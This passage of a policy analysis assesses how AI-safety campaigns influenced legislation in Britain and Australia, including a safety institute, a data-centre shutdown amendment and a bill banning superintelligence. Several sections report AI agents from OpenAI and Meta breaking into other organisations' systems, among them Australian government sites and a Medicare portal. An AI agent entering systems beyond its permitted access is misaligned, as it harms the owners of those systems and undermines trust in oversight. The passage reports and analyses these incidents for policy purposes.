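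| Adoption | Probable, together with party competition | Probable, together with national vetoes and supermarkets |
| Enforcement | Mixed, and now under threat of repeal | Strong: almost no GM farming twenty years later |

Like the biotechnology firms of the 1990s, AI companies are wealthy and promise enormous benefits from a technology that many people distrust. But shoppers could refuse GM food while giving up almost nothing, whereas half of Britons use AI every week. A pause on training new models would still let them keep the products they have. A European country could also keep a GM crop out of its own fields, but it can't stop a company in California from training a model. Governments see AI as a contest with China, and GM seeds never had such strategic importance.

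These two cases are also weak guides for AI campaigners because both campaigns won. lgonza and a co-author had the same problem when they compared ControlAI only with well-known and relatively successful campaigns. A study of winners will find simple demands, broad coalitions and good timing, but many losing campaigns may have had these too. The Hungarian climate bill had a broad coalition behind it but lacked good timing. Anti-GM activists in the 1980s had neither public attention nor a crisis that helped them, and few people would study them today if they had stopped in 1995.

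### What moved politicians in autumn 2026?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Meta broke into the systems of other organisations. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, issued his warning on 8 September. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then personally estimated the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at above 10%, although he considered current models low-risk. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported a surge of public attention.

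Politicians became more active in September, with the British letter asking for a ban on superintelligence, the call for stronger oversight at the United Nations, and a push for AI bills in Congress. Campaigners had wanted all of this, but a well-informed politician who had never met a campaigner might also have acted in response to the summer's events.

Dates can rule out some explanations for a policy change. On 18 March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and colleagues from three parties tabled an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Sobel drafted it with input from ControlAI, according to lgonza and the co-author. The summer's incidents came months later and can't have caused the amendment, so this is good evidence that ControlAI influenced its wording. The Commons had yet to consider the amendment in May, so the case is not evidence that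 ControlAI influenced adoption.

The September letter is harder to assess because researchers would need to know when each legislator agreed to sign. Those who agreed before 8 September can't have been responding to Coxon, though they may have been responding to the hacking. ControlAI could publish these dates, and would have a stronger claim to credit if most fell before the summer.

Comparing legislators who had received a briefing with those who hadn't would show more, because both groups saw the same news. Suppose, using invented numbers, that support for a ban rose from 20% to 45% among MPs whom ControlAI had briefed, and from 5% to 20% among the others. The news could explain the 15-point rise among the others. Subtracting that from the briefed group's 25-point rise gives 10 points as a first estimate of what the briefings added.

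This estimate could be too high, because MPs who accept a meeting about superintelligence may be those who would have reacted more strongly to the news anyway. It could also be too low, because ControlAI's supporters talk to their colleagues and may have influenced MPs the campaign never met. A campaign could remove the first problem by choosing at random whom to contact first. ControlAI can no longer do this in Britain, where it has approached every legislator, but it could still try it with congressional offices or in the Bundestag.

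Comparing countries is a rougher test. News of the hacking and of Coxon's resignation spread worldwide, while the strength of campaigns varied widely. If parliaments where campaigners had briefed many members responded more than similar parliaments where they had briefed few, that would be evidence that the campaigns had an effect. Researchers would still have to allow for other differences, such as how much each country depends on American AI companies and whether an election was near.

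Interviews with officials would help too, especially with those who have no reason to flatter a campaign. Miliband publicly praised Friends of the Earth when announcing the climate bill, but politicians have reasons to be gracious, so his adviser's private confirmation several years later is more convincing.

Even perfect evidence might not let anyone divide the credit for a law. If the law needed both a frightening incident and a group with a bill ready, it would make no sense to give the incident 70% of the credit and the group 30%. A donor can more usefully ask whether the same incident would have led to a worse policy, or to none, if the group had not existed.

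### Do prepared groups turn events into policy?

Many campaigners believe this is their main purpose. Social Change Lab argued in Waging Nonviolence that trigger events mostly amplify movements that already exist, as Chernobyl did for opponents of nuclear power. The political scientist John Kingdon developed a similar theory for policy, in which problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop largely separately. Occasionally they come together and open a "policy window", when those who already have a solution can attach it to the problem people are now worried about.

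Friends of the Earth fits this theory well, since it had a draft bill more than a year before Cameron's endorsement. But the theory is easy to fit to any outcome, because a law's passage can be credited to a prepared group and an open window, and the lack of one blamed on a closed window. To be useful, it has to make predictions that could fail. It implies that laws passed after a crisis should resemble proposals written before it, and that places with prepared groups should respond more than places without them. It would count against the theory if the comparison of legislators showed that briefed MPs moved no further than the rest.

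Preparation may also take less time than campaigners think, as Irreplaceable's quickly organised walkout suggests. But the walkout is evidence only about gathering a crowd, and a workable treaty on superintelligence would presumably take longer to write.

Kingdon thought policy windows usually close within months. Carter and Jacobs found that the British window for climate policy stayed open for at least four years because each party feared looking less green than its rivals. Parties have not yet competed in this way over AI. In the United States, liberals and conservatives have been moving apart on AI, which could close the window sooner.

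AI companies, security agencies and regulators also have proposals ready. After an AI agent breaks into someone else's computers, a minister may find it easier to require better containment and prompt reporting than to ban superintelligence. In that case, PauseAI and ControlAI might have helped to put AI on the agenda even though other people wrote the law.

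## Australia: expert letters, an election scorecard and a safety institute

In Australia, the charity Good Ancestors and its coalition, Australians for AI Safety, asked the government for a safety institute and an AI Act with mandatory guardrails. Ministers announced the institute in November 2025, but in April 2026 they chose to rely on existing laws instead of an AI Act. Seven months later, after an OpenAI agent broke into a government website, they promised binding rules for frontier AI companies.

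### How the institute became the main demand

Australians for AI Safety sent its first letter to Ed Husic, then the industry minister, in July 2023. The letter did not ask for an institute, but the campaign's press release pointed out that Singapore was developing tests for AI, other countries were considering government laboratories, and Australia had proposed nothing similar. The campaign called the signatories a cross-section of Australian AI expertise but did not say how many there were.

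In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, Australia and other governments committed to "create or expand AI safety institutes", which gave the campaign a promise to hold ministers to. That August, Greg Sadler, who runs Good Ancestors and speaks for the coalition, gave evidence to a Senate committee on AI adoption. More than 40 experts joined the coalition's written submission, which asked for an institute. According to Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*, a Microsoft executive told the same inquiry that Australia would benefit from joining the international network of institutes. After hearing what Britain and Canada spent on their institutes, the independent senator David Pocock called it "very doable".

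The committee as a whole did not take up the idea. *Dissenting report*, by opposition senators McGrath and Reynolds, quotes all 13 recommendations from the committee's final report of November 2024, and none is for a safety institute. Pocock recommended one separately. The committee's first recommendation was a new law on high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy, which would explicitly cover general-purpose models. The government later created a safety institute but declined to pass the law.

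In January 2025 Good Ancestors made an economic case to the Treasury for a safety institute. Its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) argues that Australians are unusually worried about AI, that this slows its adoption, and that an institute able to test AI models would give people more confidence to use them. The charity proposed spending A$8–50 million a year on the institute, which it estimated was at most about 0.1% of the A$45–600 billion that AI might add to the economy each year by 2030.

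The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is misleading, because most of those benefits would presumably arrive without an institute. The percentage would be just as small if the institute had no effect on adoption. The argument was still well chosen politically, because a minister who dismissed talk of catastrophe could support an institute for the sake of productivity.

### The 2025 election

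The campaign published a new open letter on 24 March 2025, about six weeks before the federal election. *Australians for AI Safety's AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election (2025)* calls for an AI safety institute and an AI Act, and says that Australia was the only Seoul signatory yet to create an institute. Good Ancestors chose demands it thought an Australian government could realistically meet. It also expected a close result, which might have given small parties and independents the balance of power.

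The coalition held an online town hall, sent the letter to candidates and published a scorecard of their positions. Voters could use the coalition's website to email local candidates who had not answered. Australians for AI Safety's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the scorecard results three days before the vote.

| Party or candidates | Position on an institute and an AI Act |
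|---|---|
| Greens, Animal Justice Party, Indigenous-Aboriginal Party, Trumpet of Patriots | Full support for both |
| David Pocock and some other independents | Support for both |
| Labor (in government) | Unclear |
| Coalition of Liberals and Nationals (in opposition) | Unclear, though critical of Labor's inaction |
| Libertarian Party | Generally opposed to both as "government schemes" |

The campaign had support from the left and the populist right, but not from either of the parties that could form a government. Labor then won a large majority in the lower house, so it did not need the independents' votes there. The campaign says tens of thousands of Australians used the scorecard, which is a good number for a small charity but less than 1% of the 18 million people on the electoral roll. Nobody has shown that the scorecard changed any votes.

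After the election, Tim Ayres replaced Husic. Australians for AI Safety's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025) reports that Ayres received the letter, which by then had "hundreds" of signatories, on his first day. The campaign had often criticised Husic for being slow. But he had run the consultation on mandatory guardrails, so his departure may have hurt the campaign's second demand.

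### A small institute

Ayres and his assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, announced the Australian AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025. It would assess new AI capabilities, advise where laws needed updating, and work with similar bodies abroad. Sadler said this "wouldn't have happened without sustained effort" from the people who had signed letters, made submissions and contacted MPs. Others in the coalition were more cautious. In Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), two researchers described what they wanted for the institute. Michael Noetel wanted a leader with credibility in Silicon Valley, and Alexander Saeri wanted enough money to hire scarce experts and a mission focused on severe risks from frontier AI.

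The government provided A$29.8 million over four years, then A$7.9 million a year. Both work out slightly below the range Good Ancestors had proposed. The British institute has £66 million a year, well over ten times as much, for a population about two and a half times as large.

Good Ancestors had also asked 139 professionals in AI safety and policy what would attract them to the institute. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reports that more than half would turn down a job there if its funding were below $10 million a year. The institute's funding is below that level. An overly bureaucratic culture would put off nine in ten respondents. Not all of them shared Saeri's view of the mission. Fifty-eight per cent wanted the institute to cover both catastrophic risks and broader harms such as bias, while 31% wanted it to focus on catastrophic risks.

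The institute has still managed to recruit. Charlton's *AI Safety Forum* speech of July 2026 names Kate Conroy as its head and mentions staff who previously worked at Google DeepMind and the British institute. Paul Salmon, a professor who had publicly backed the campaign's 2025 letter, was about to become its safety science research lead. Charlton said the institute had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. It had signed agreements to share testing methods with its British and Canadian counterparts, and had two research projects under way. One, with the Gradient Institute, studies what can go wrong when large numbers of AI agents interact. The other, led by the national science agency CSIRO, studies how people can oversee very capable systems.

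Hunter Jay, who directs the Sydney AI Safety Space, thinks the institute is too small and took too long to set up. In *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, Jay (2026) also accuses the government of ignoring both the misuse of powerful models and the possible loss of control over them. The charge about misuse goes too far, since the government's document mentions a group of agencies working on AI and synthetic biology. The charge about loss of control fits that document better than it fits the government as a whole, because Charlton devoted much of his speech three months later to systems that pursue goals their makers never intended.

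### Would Australia have created it anyway?

Good Ancestors had access to officials. Sadler spent 15 years in the public service, including as a senior political adviser. In a funding appeal, Good Ancestors reports having about ten times as many meetings with elected officials as in the previous year, and says the government has used its briefs in internal decisions. It adds that it cannot publish all of its evidence. Officials sometimes said they had heard similar ideas elsewhere, which the charity takes as a sign that its public campaigning was reaching them, but they may have heard those ideas from people outside the campaign.

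The charity is better funded than most pause campaigners. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $582,000 in grants to it over two years, and the British institute has paid for some of the charity's research.

Ministers have not publicly credited the campaign. *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Ayres and Charlton, 2025) does not mention it, and the government's response to the Senate committee thanks everyone who made a submission. Charlton was warmer in a speech, calling civil society groups "most important" to AI safety, but he was speaking to an audience of those groups and named none of the campaigners.

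The campaign and the government made similar arguments, but this is weak evidence of influence. The 2025 letter compared AI safety with aviation safety and said that Australians would not adopt AI until they trusted it. Charlton used the same comparison and called safety "the enabler" of AI's benefits. However, the consultancy KPMG and the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body, had also linked trust to adoption, and aviation is a common comparison in AI policy.

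The timing weakens the campaign's larger claim. In Seoul in May 2024, Husic promised an institute, three months before the campaign told the Senate committee that Australia needed one. Britain, the United States, Japan and several other countries already had institutes or were creating them. Some campaigners believe their work in 2023 made ministers more open to AI safety at international summits, but they have offered no documents or testimony to support this.

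However, the promise looked as if it might lapse. A year after Seoul, Australia still had no institute, the Senate committee had not asked for one, and neither major party would commit to one in the election. If Australia had simply been following its allies, it would probably have acted sooner. The campaign kept reminding ministers of the promise, which very likely had some effect.

By the campaign's own account, the Business Council of Australia, the Tech Policy Design Institute and Electronic Frontiers Australia had also called for an institute. So had the independent MP Kate Chaney, whose November 2025 policy paper was entirely about an institute and called it a "no-regret" first step (Chaney, 2025). The government was also about to publish a National AI Plan that was mostly about investment and adoption, and an institute gave the government something to say about safety. A self-described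 outsider wrote in *The AI people have been right a lot* that Good Ancestors had "probably contributed in some way", which seems about right. The campaign may well have led the government to set up the institute sooner, but the evidence does not show that Australia would have gone without one if there had been no campaign.

### Why there was no AI Act

Official sources gave the campaign a stronger case for its second demand. In January 2024 the industry department had concluded that "existing laws do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur". Husic's consultation listed an economy-wide AI Act as an option, and the Senate committee recommended it.

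In its reply to the committee, tabled on 1 April 2026, the Australian Government (2026) instead said that established laws on privacy, consumer protection, workplace safety and similar subjects would remain the foundation for dealing with AI. It also stressed that the new institute would not be a regulator. Charlton later explained that regulators who already understood their own sectors could act faster than a single new system. This makes sense for a medical device or a hiring tool, but is less convincing for a general-purpose model, which may cause harm in many sectors or in areas no regulator covers.

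The decision was close to what industry bodies had asked for. McGrath and Reynolds cite the Financial Services Council, which warned against red tape, and the Governance Institute of Australia, which wanted the government to review existing laws. They also cite DIGI, a digital industry group, which wanted ministers to clarify and strengthen those laws before passing new ones. The two senators accepted an AI Act only as a "last resort", but called the government's inaction a disgrace.

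American pressure may also have mattered. In March 2025 a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta complained to the Trump administration about Australia's proposed rules for high-risk AI. The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025) predicted that an AI Act would therefore face "a rocky political path", and that an institute would avoid this problem. Ministers have not said that they dropped the Act for this reason.

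The campaign won the safety institute, which large companies supported, but not the policy they resisted. By Martin Gilens's reasoning, winning a policy that powerful groups also wanted is weak evidence of influence. But the institute was much cheaper and easier to create than the other policy, so ministers might have made the same choices without hearing from any company.

On the day it tabled its reply, the government also signed an agreement with Anthropic to collaborate on AI (Department of Finance, 2026). Jay notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was in Canberra that day, warning that the cyber and biological risks were serious. The agreement therefore does not mean that Anthropic was arguing against regulation.

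Good Ancestors kept asking for an AI Act and looked for less obvious allies, including unions, youth groups and churches. Two regional synods of the Uniting Church in Australia worked with it on postcards for members to sign and send to Ayres. Signatories welcome the planned institute and ask for an AI Act, a requirement that companies selling AI report significant harms, and the safety measures in the National AI Plan, such as an incident response plan. The postcards do not mention extinction or superintelligence. The church has not said how many people sent a postcard.

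### The Medicare breach

In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The next month, Charlton described rogue behaviour by AI as still confined to testing. OpenAI says it learned of the break-in only in August, and it told the government in September.

The company's agents had entered at least four Australian government websites, including the portal, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). OpenAI said that the breach was unintentional and had exposed no private information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and commissioned a rapid review. In October another OpenAI executive, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee, as White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to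 Australia Medicare portal breach*.

On 10 November Albanese announced a new regulator and mandatory standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) lists the main duties. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents. The institute would carry out the evaluations. The government also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, though several are only to consider a measure, such as a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm.

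The plan would meet much of the campaign's second demand, but leaves some of it out.

| | The campaign's AI Act | The plan of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of frontier models | Mandatory guardrails | Mandatory standards, with a regulator to enforce them |
| Organisations that use AI for high-risk purposes | Mandatory guardrails | No new duties announced |
| Liability for harm | Clear liability for developers and users | Penalties for breaking the standards, and a possible criminal offence |

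The breach is by far the best explanation for the change. Albanese had already promised AI laws in July, but The Jakarta Post's *Australian PM says to enact laws to govern AI* (2026) describes these as covering copyright and data centres' use of power and water. Charlton was still defending the use of existing regulators that month. The campaign had been asking for an AI Act without success since at least March 2025, and the government promised binding rules within about seven weeks of the breach becoming public. Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher, told Reuters in September that ministers seemed to have decided that local concern about AI outweighed the risk of American retaliation.

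Mandatory reporting appears both on the church's postcards and in the review, but it is an obvious idea after a company took so long to report a breach, and Australia already required firms to disclose intrusions within 72 hours. The review's wording is a little more revealing. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a recommendation that companies report "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents. This is a technical term from AI safety research that a review confined to computer security might have left out. The postcards don't use it, but the AI Safety Institute was one of the agencies that took part in the review.

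The campaign may therefore have influenced the new rules indirectly, by helping to create a body that could advise on them. Nobody outside government can check this yet, because ministers have published the recommendations but not the full report. Albanese suggested they withheld it for national security reasons.

Parliament also still has to pass legislation for the promised rules, and companies will have a chance to weaken it. The institute must then evaluate the models of some of the world's richest companies, a much bigger job than the one it had when the government set its budget. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has already asked where the government will find people able to do this work.

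## United Kingdom: from parliamentary debates to a bill banning superintelligence

Britain has had a government institute for testing AI since 2023, but companies choose whether to cooperate with it. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the most powerful models, but ministers have not delivered it. Campaigners have pushed for binding rules through an open letter, three parliamentary debates, amendments to a government bill and, in September 2026, a bill that would ban superintelligence.

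### The letter to Demis Hassabis

In August 2025 PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. The letter, signed by more than 60 British politicians, accused the company of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading developers had made at the Seoul summit in 2024. TIME, which broke the story, established that Google had not given the AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro.

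PauseAI UK includes this sequence in its track record without quite claiming to have caused it. Google may already have planned to share the newer model. The institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of that year, so companies were used to working with it. The TIME article alone could also have embarrassed Google, although TIME might not have written it without the letter. Two models are too few to show a change of policy. To credit the letter, a researcher would need to know when Google decided to share Gemini 3 Pro and whether its staff discussed the letter when deciding.

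### A debate in Westminster Hall

Several of the letter's signatories spoke in a debate on AI safety held on 10 December 2025 in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. PauseAI UK had proposed the debate, sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened the debate, thanked two PauseAI organisers by name and urged colleagues to read their briefing, according to the official record republished by Parallel Parliament (2025). Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK believes that Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru and Shockat Adam, another independent, also used the group's notes.

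None of the three asked for exactly what PauseAI wants. Mohamed warned of extinction at length, but asked for an AI bill and perhaps a select committee on AI. Adam told MPs that the question was "not whether to halt its progression" but how to make AI safe. He also described how lobbyists had killed a safety bill in California. PauseAI had screened a documentary about that bill in Parliament in October, to about two MPs, one peer and a few staff, which may have prompted his remark. Lake came closest, calling for a global prohibition on superintelligence until people can understand and control it. He asked the government to bring the United States and China together, as it had at Bletchley Park.

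Ten other backbenchers spoke, mostly about harms people already face. Labour's Chris Evans discussed the piracy of novels, and Mark Sewards discussed an AI version of himself that he had shut down because it gave him more work. Anneliese Dodds, a former Labour minister, came closer to the subject of the Hassabis letter. She doubted the government's view that AI companies were keeping their international commitments, and asked for mandatory evaluations of frontier models.

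The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that Britain should regulate most AI at the point of use, because the risks arise there. He would not say when an AI bill might come. MPs can't vote on the subject of a Westminster Hall debate, so they ended by agreeing that they had "considered AI safety". PauseAI UK gained a working relationship with Mohamed, who later asked for its help with questions to ministers.

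### Two debates in the House of Lords

ControlAI's supporters secured two debates in the Lords the following month. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first on 8 January 2026 and thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban. ControlAI wants all three, and its later bill contained both the domestic ban and a duty to seek a treaty. But Fairfax was interested in the subject long before ControlAI existed, and had first spoken about it in the Lords in his twenties.

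Other speeches drew on the campaign's material. Baroness Ritchie, a Labour peer, said ControlAI's advisers had told her no technical solution was in sight. Several speakers cited the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which opens ControlAI's briefings. Baroness Cass said she could drop some of her quotations because her colleagues had already used them.

Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, wanted a commission like the one Mary Warnock chaired on human fertilisation in the early 1980s. Warnock's commission proposed a 14-day limit on research on human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only a couple of days, and the rule has lasted 40 years. This precedent appeals to people who want to limit superintelligence before anyone can build it. However, a national rule can control embryo research in British laboratories much more easily than it can control AI models trained abroad.

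Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, opened the second debate on 29 January by asking about plans for an international moratorium. He thanked ControlAI, as did Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland. The ten peers who spoke before the minister were about evenly split (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Liberal Democrat Lord Strasburger called a moratorium with binding international regulation "our only hope". Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium desirable but impossible in the short term, because Donald Trump would not regulate AI or help others do so. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer who had talked to colleagues at the AI Security Institute, thought nobody could enforce one.

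The case for a moratorium depends largely on whether other countries could detect cheating. Lord Markham, a Conservative, pointed out that North Korea acquired nuclear weapons even though they require huge facilities that others can observe. He thought superintelligence would need fewer resources and be easier to hide, so a one-sided moratorium might let North Korea or al-Qaeda build it first. Three weeks earlier, Lord Goldsmith had argued nearly the opposite. He said the most advanced systems need state-of-the-art chips, which depend on a scarce supply of specialised machines and which companies install in massive data centres. Goldsmith's argument is stronger for today's frontier models, which a terrorist group could hardly train in secret. Markham could become right if developers learn to build such models with much less computing power, and a treaty that relied on tracking chips would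 then stop working.

Supporters of a treaty also cited precedents, including the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, said every country signed the protocol within two years, but it did not have universal membership until 2009. Countries could give up the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer more easily because industry could replace them.

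Ministers committed to very little. In the first debate, Lord Leong doubted that a single AI bill could cover everything. Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether regulating only the use of AI meant exempting its developers, and Leong replied that the government was still working out at what level to regulate. In the second debate, Baroness Lloyd said she could not speculate about legislation, and offered no plan for a moratorium. She argued that leading the world in developing and deploying AI would keep Britain safest.

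### Emergency powers over data centres

Campaigners then tried to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government measure to update Britain's cyber security rules. The bill was likely to pass, so anything MPs added to it had a good chance of becoming law. In March 2026, with ControlAI's help, Labour's Alex Sobel tabled new clause 12 (NC12), which would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems as a last resort. lgonza and a co-author report that 11 MPs co-sponsored it.

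The minister could have used this power only in an "AI security or operational emergency". UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) defined this as an emergency in which an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to a compromise of important computer systems, and which threatened large-scale disruption to infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. Computer Weekly called the proposal a "kill switch".

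NC12 would have required the government to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. It would not have restricted what companies could develop, and a British minister could not have used it to shut down a data centre abroad. lgonza and the co-author call NC12 the first proposed British legislation to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national security. Goldsmith had raised the underlying idea in January, when he asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do.

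NC12 appears to have failed. On 3 June Parliament's website still marked it "No decision". MPs completed the bill's remaining Commons stages on 16 June. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reports that they voted on three amendments, rejecting one about reliance on foreign technology by 255 votes to 77. UK Parliament lists a Lords version of the bill dated 17 June. Three months later, ControlAI included a similar emergency power in its own bill, which it would have had little reason to do if NC12 had been about to become law.

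PauseAI UK also proposed amendments to the cyber bill. Mohamed tabled one, and PauseAI then asked other MPs to co-sign it. Lake didn't table any but stayed in touch. PauseAI's account of this work doesn't describe what Mohamed's amendment would have done. The amendment very probably failed as well, since governments with large majorities rarely accept changes from independent MPs.

### What the superintelligence bill would ban

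On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI had drafted it and published the text the day before, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), Perrigo linked British and American bills to fears of powerful systems escaping human control. Sobel had already announced in PoliticsHome that he would table the bill that month, so Jacob Coxon's warning, which came on the day it was introduced, can't have prompted it.

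ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by the danger it poses to the state. An AI system qualifies if it could seriously damage British security because it can neutralise, evade or otherwise defeat the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. This avoids having to measure intelligence, but read literally, the definition might cover an AI that hacked well enough to disable police computers, even if it was mediocre at everything else. Developers would also struggle to test for it, since nobody can safely find out whether a system could defeat an army.

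The bill therefore also controls what it calls precursors to superintelligence.

| What the bill covers | Meaning | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | AI that can defeat or evade the authorities and so endanger national security | A crime to develop, deploy or operate it |
| Precursor skills | Hacking, harmful manipulation, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, without meaningful human direction | A crime to deliberately make AI materially better at them; developers must take precautions against doing so by accident |
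| Precursor accelerants | AI that does much of the work of AI research without human approval at each stage | A crime to pursue it |
| Precursor resources | Computing power for AI | Designated suppliers must record who uses it and report to the government |

Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for life. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and courts would normally have to order the models destroyed. Developers could not defend themselves by saying that they meant well or had followed a voluntary safety code. The responsible scaling policies that ControlAI has opposed since 2023 would therefore give them no legal protection.

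The rules on precursors would affect companies long before anyone built a superintelligence. As Mohamed told MPs, AI companies are already pursuing AI that can speed up their own research. They might continue if people approved each stage, but they would lose some of the speed they want. Ordinary improvements are a harder case, because a model that gets better at programming will often get better at finding security flaws. A company could therefore struggle to train a stronger general-purpose model in Britain without breaking the rules.

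ControlAI's draft bill requires the government to explain why its precautions go no further than the threat warrants. Companies could keep improving most of their products if ministers interpreted this requirement strictly, but if ministers were more cautious, the ban could work within Britain much like PauseAI's proposed pause.

A company would commit an offence only if a substantial part of the work took place in Britain, so it could do the same work entirely in California without breaking this law. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, might have to stop some of its research or move it abroad.

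The bill would require the home secretary to seek a worldwide ban by treaty. The home secretary would have to convene a ministerial meeting with other countries at least twice a year and report annually to Parliament, starting with the government's negotiating aims. But the home secretary would only have to try, so a reluctant one could hold the meetings and achieve nothing. Giving the job to the Home Office would at least take it away from the technology department, which often meets AI companies.

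The text still has mistakes. For example, the penalty for ignoring the precautions refers to a subsection about the government's own reviews. A committee of MPs could easily correct this, but the bill is unlikely to get that far.

### A second reading that did not happen

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in the Commons in favour of a new law. Another MP may speak against it, and if the House agrees, the backbencher can introduce the bill. MPs then debate the bill's general principles at second reading, but time for this is scarce, and bills from MPs who won a place in a ballot get priority. Parallel Parliament says that other private members' bills are unlikely to progress unless they are high on the day's agenda or nobody objects. MLex notes that MPs often propose such bills to raise awareness.

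Sobel aimed his speech at a wide audience. Pinsent Masons quotes him as saying that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and that Britain needed to "take back control". "Take back control" was the slogan of the campaign to leave the EU, and might appeal to Conservatives who dislike regulation but care about sovereignty.

The letter from more than 70 MPs and peers to Andy Burnham followed three days later. Stan reports that they wanted him to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to build "a coalition of the willing" behind an international agreement. Many signatories were established supporters. John McDonnell, for instance, had co-sponsored NC12, and Goldsmith and Foster had spoken in the January debates. Their continued support suggests that their commitment went beyond signing a statement, but new names would have put more pressure on Burnham.

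The government said that the bill was not the right approach. Its second reading was due on 13 November but did not take place that day. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists 22 private members' bills for second reading, but not Sobel's. Thirteen of the 22 came from the Conservative MP for Christchurch. An MP can set a later date, but Sobel's bill would probably join another long queue.

### The government's promise

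Labour's manifesto promise was much more modest than Sobel's bill, since it did not propose to ban any models. In the December 2025 debate, the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer complained that ministers had repeatedly delayed acting on the promise. He said the technology secretary had suggested to a Commons committee that there would be no general AI law in this Parliament. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, was kinder, saying the minister had promised to legislate where necessary but had not committed to an AI bill.

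By July 2026 the government had a different bill in mind. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that when peers asked about AI legislation, a minister pointed to a "regulation for growth" bill, intended to help Britain take advantage of AI. The minister also said that the AI Security Institute kept the government informed about what AI models could do.

ControlAI originally asked politicians only to hold the government to its manifesto promise. Its later call for a ban may have made refusal easier, since ministers can reject a ban without explaining why they have not introduced their own, milder law. The call could also make that milder law look like a reasonable compromise, though the experiments on radical flanks suggest that a radical demand does not have this effect without radical tactics.

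Ministers don't deny that superintelligence could be dangerous. In February, Leong told the Lords that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030, and that this would significantly affect the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament, 2026). But the government thinks existing regulators understand the risks in their own sectors best, the same argument Australian ministers made for not passing an AI Act. It prefers voluntary testing because companies have used the institute's findings to strengthen their safeguards. Leong also acknowledged that American companies supply most frontier AI. The government has signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to secure access to their models, and presumably doesn't want to risk losing it.

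Leaders of AI companies have their own reasons for resisting a national ban. Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, which a British law could not guarantee. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic whom Cass quoted, wants rules that make development more transparent and has said that companies should not make all the decisions. Labour's promised regulation could satisfy Clark without a ban. Harding, who favours some limits, acknowledged the fear that legislation would drive technologists and economic growth abroad. The Conservatives argued that uncertainty about future rules was already discouraging investment, which is a reason to settle the rules quickly rather than to have none.

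Sobel and Markham disagree most about what would happen to the country that built superintelligence first. Markham expects that country to gain all the benefits, so he worries more about a hostile state building it first than about the West doing so. Sobel thinks nobody could control the system and that it would be as dangerous to its makers as to everyone else. If Sobel is right, Britain would be in danger whichever country built it first, so a British ban would be of limited use without the treaty.

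Some opponents of a moratorium would accept binding rules. Tarassenko wanted the government to consult on a law compelling AI companies to give the institute access to their models for safety testing. Such a law would not prevent superintelligence, but if it covered models before their release, Google would have had to share Gemini 2.5 Pro even if 60 politicians had not complained.

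## United States: state laws, federal pre-emption and election money

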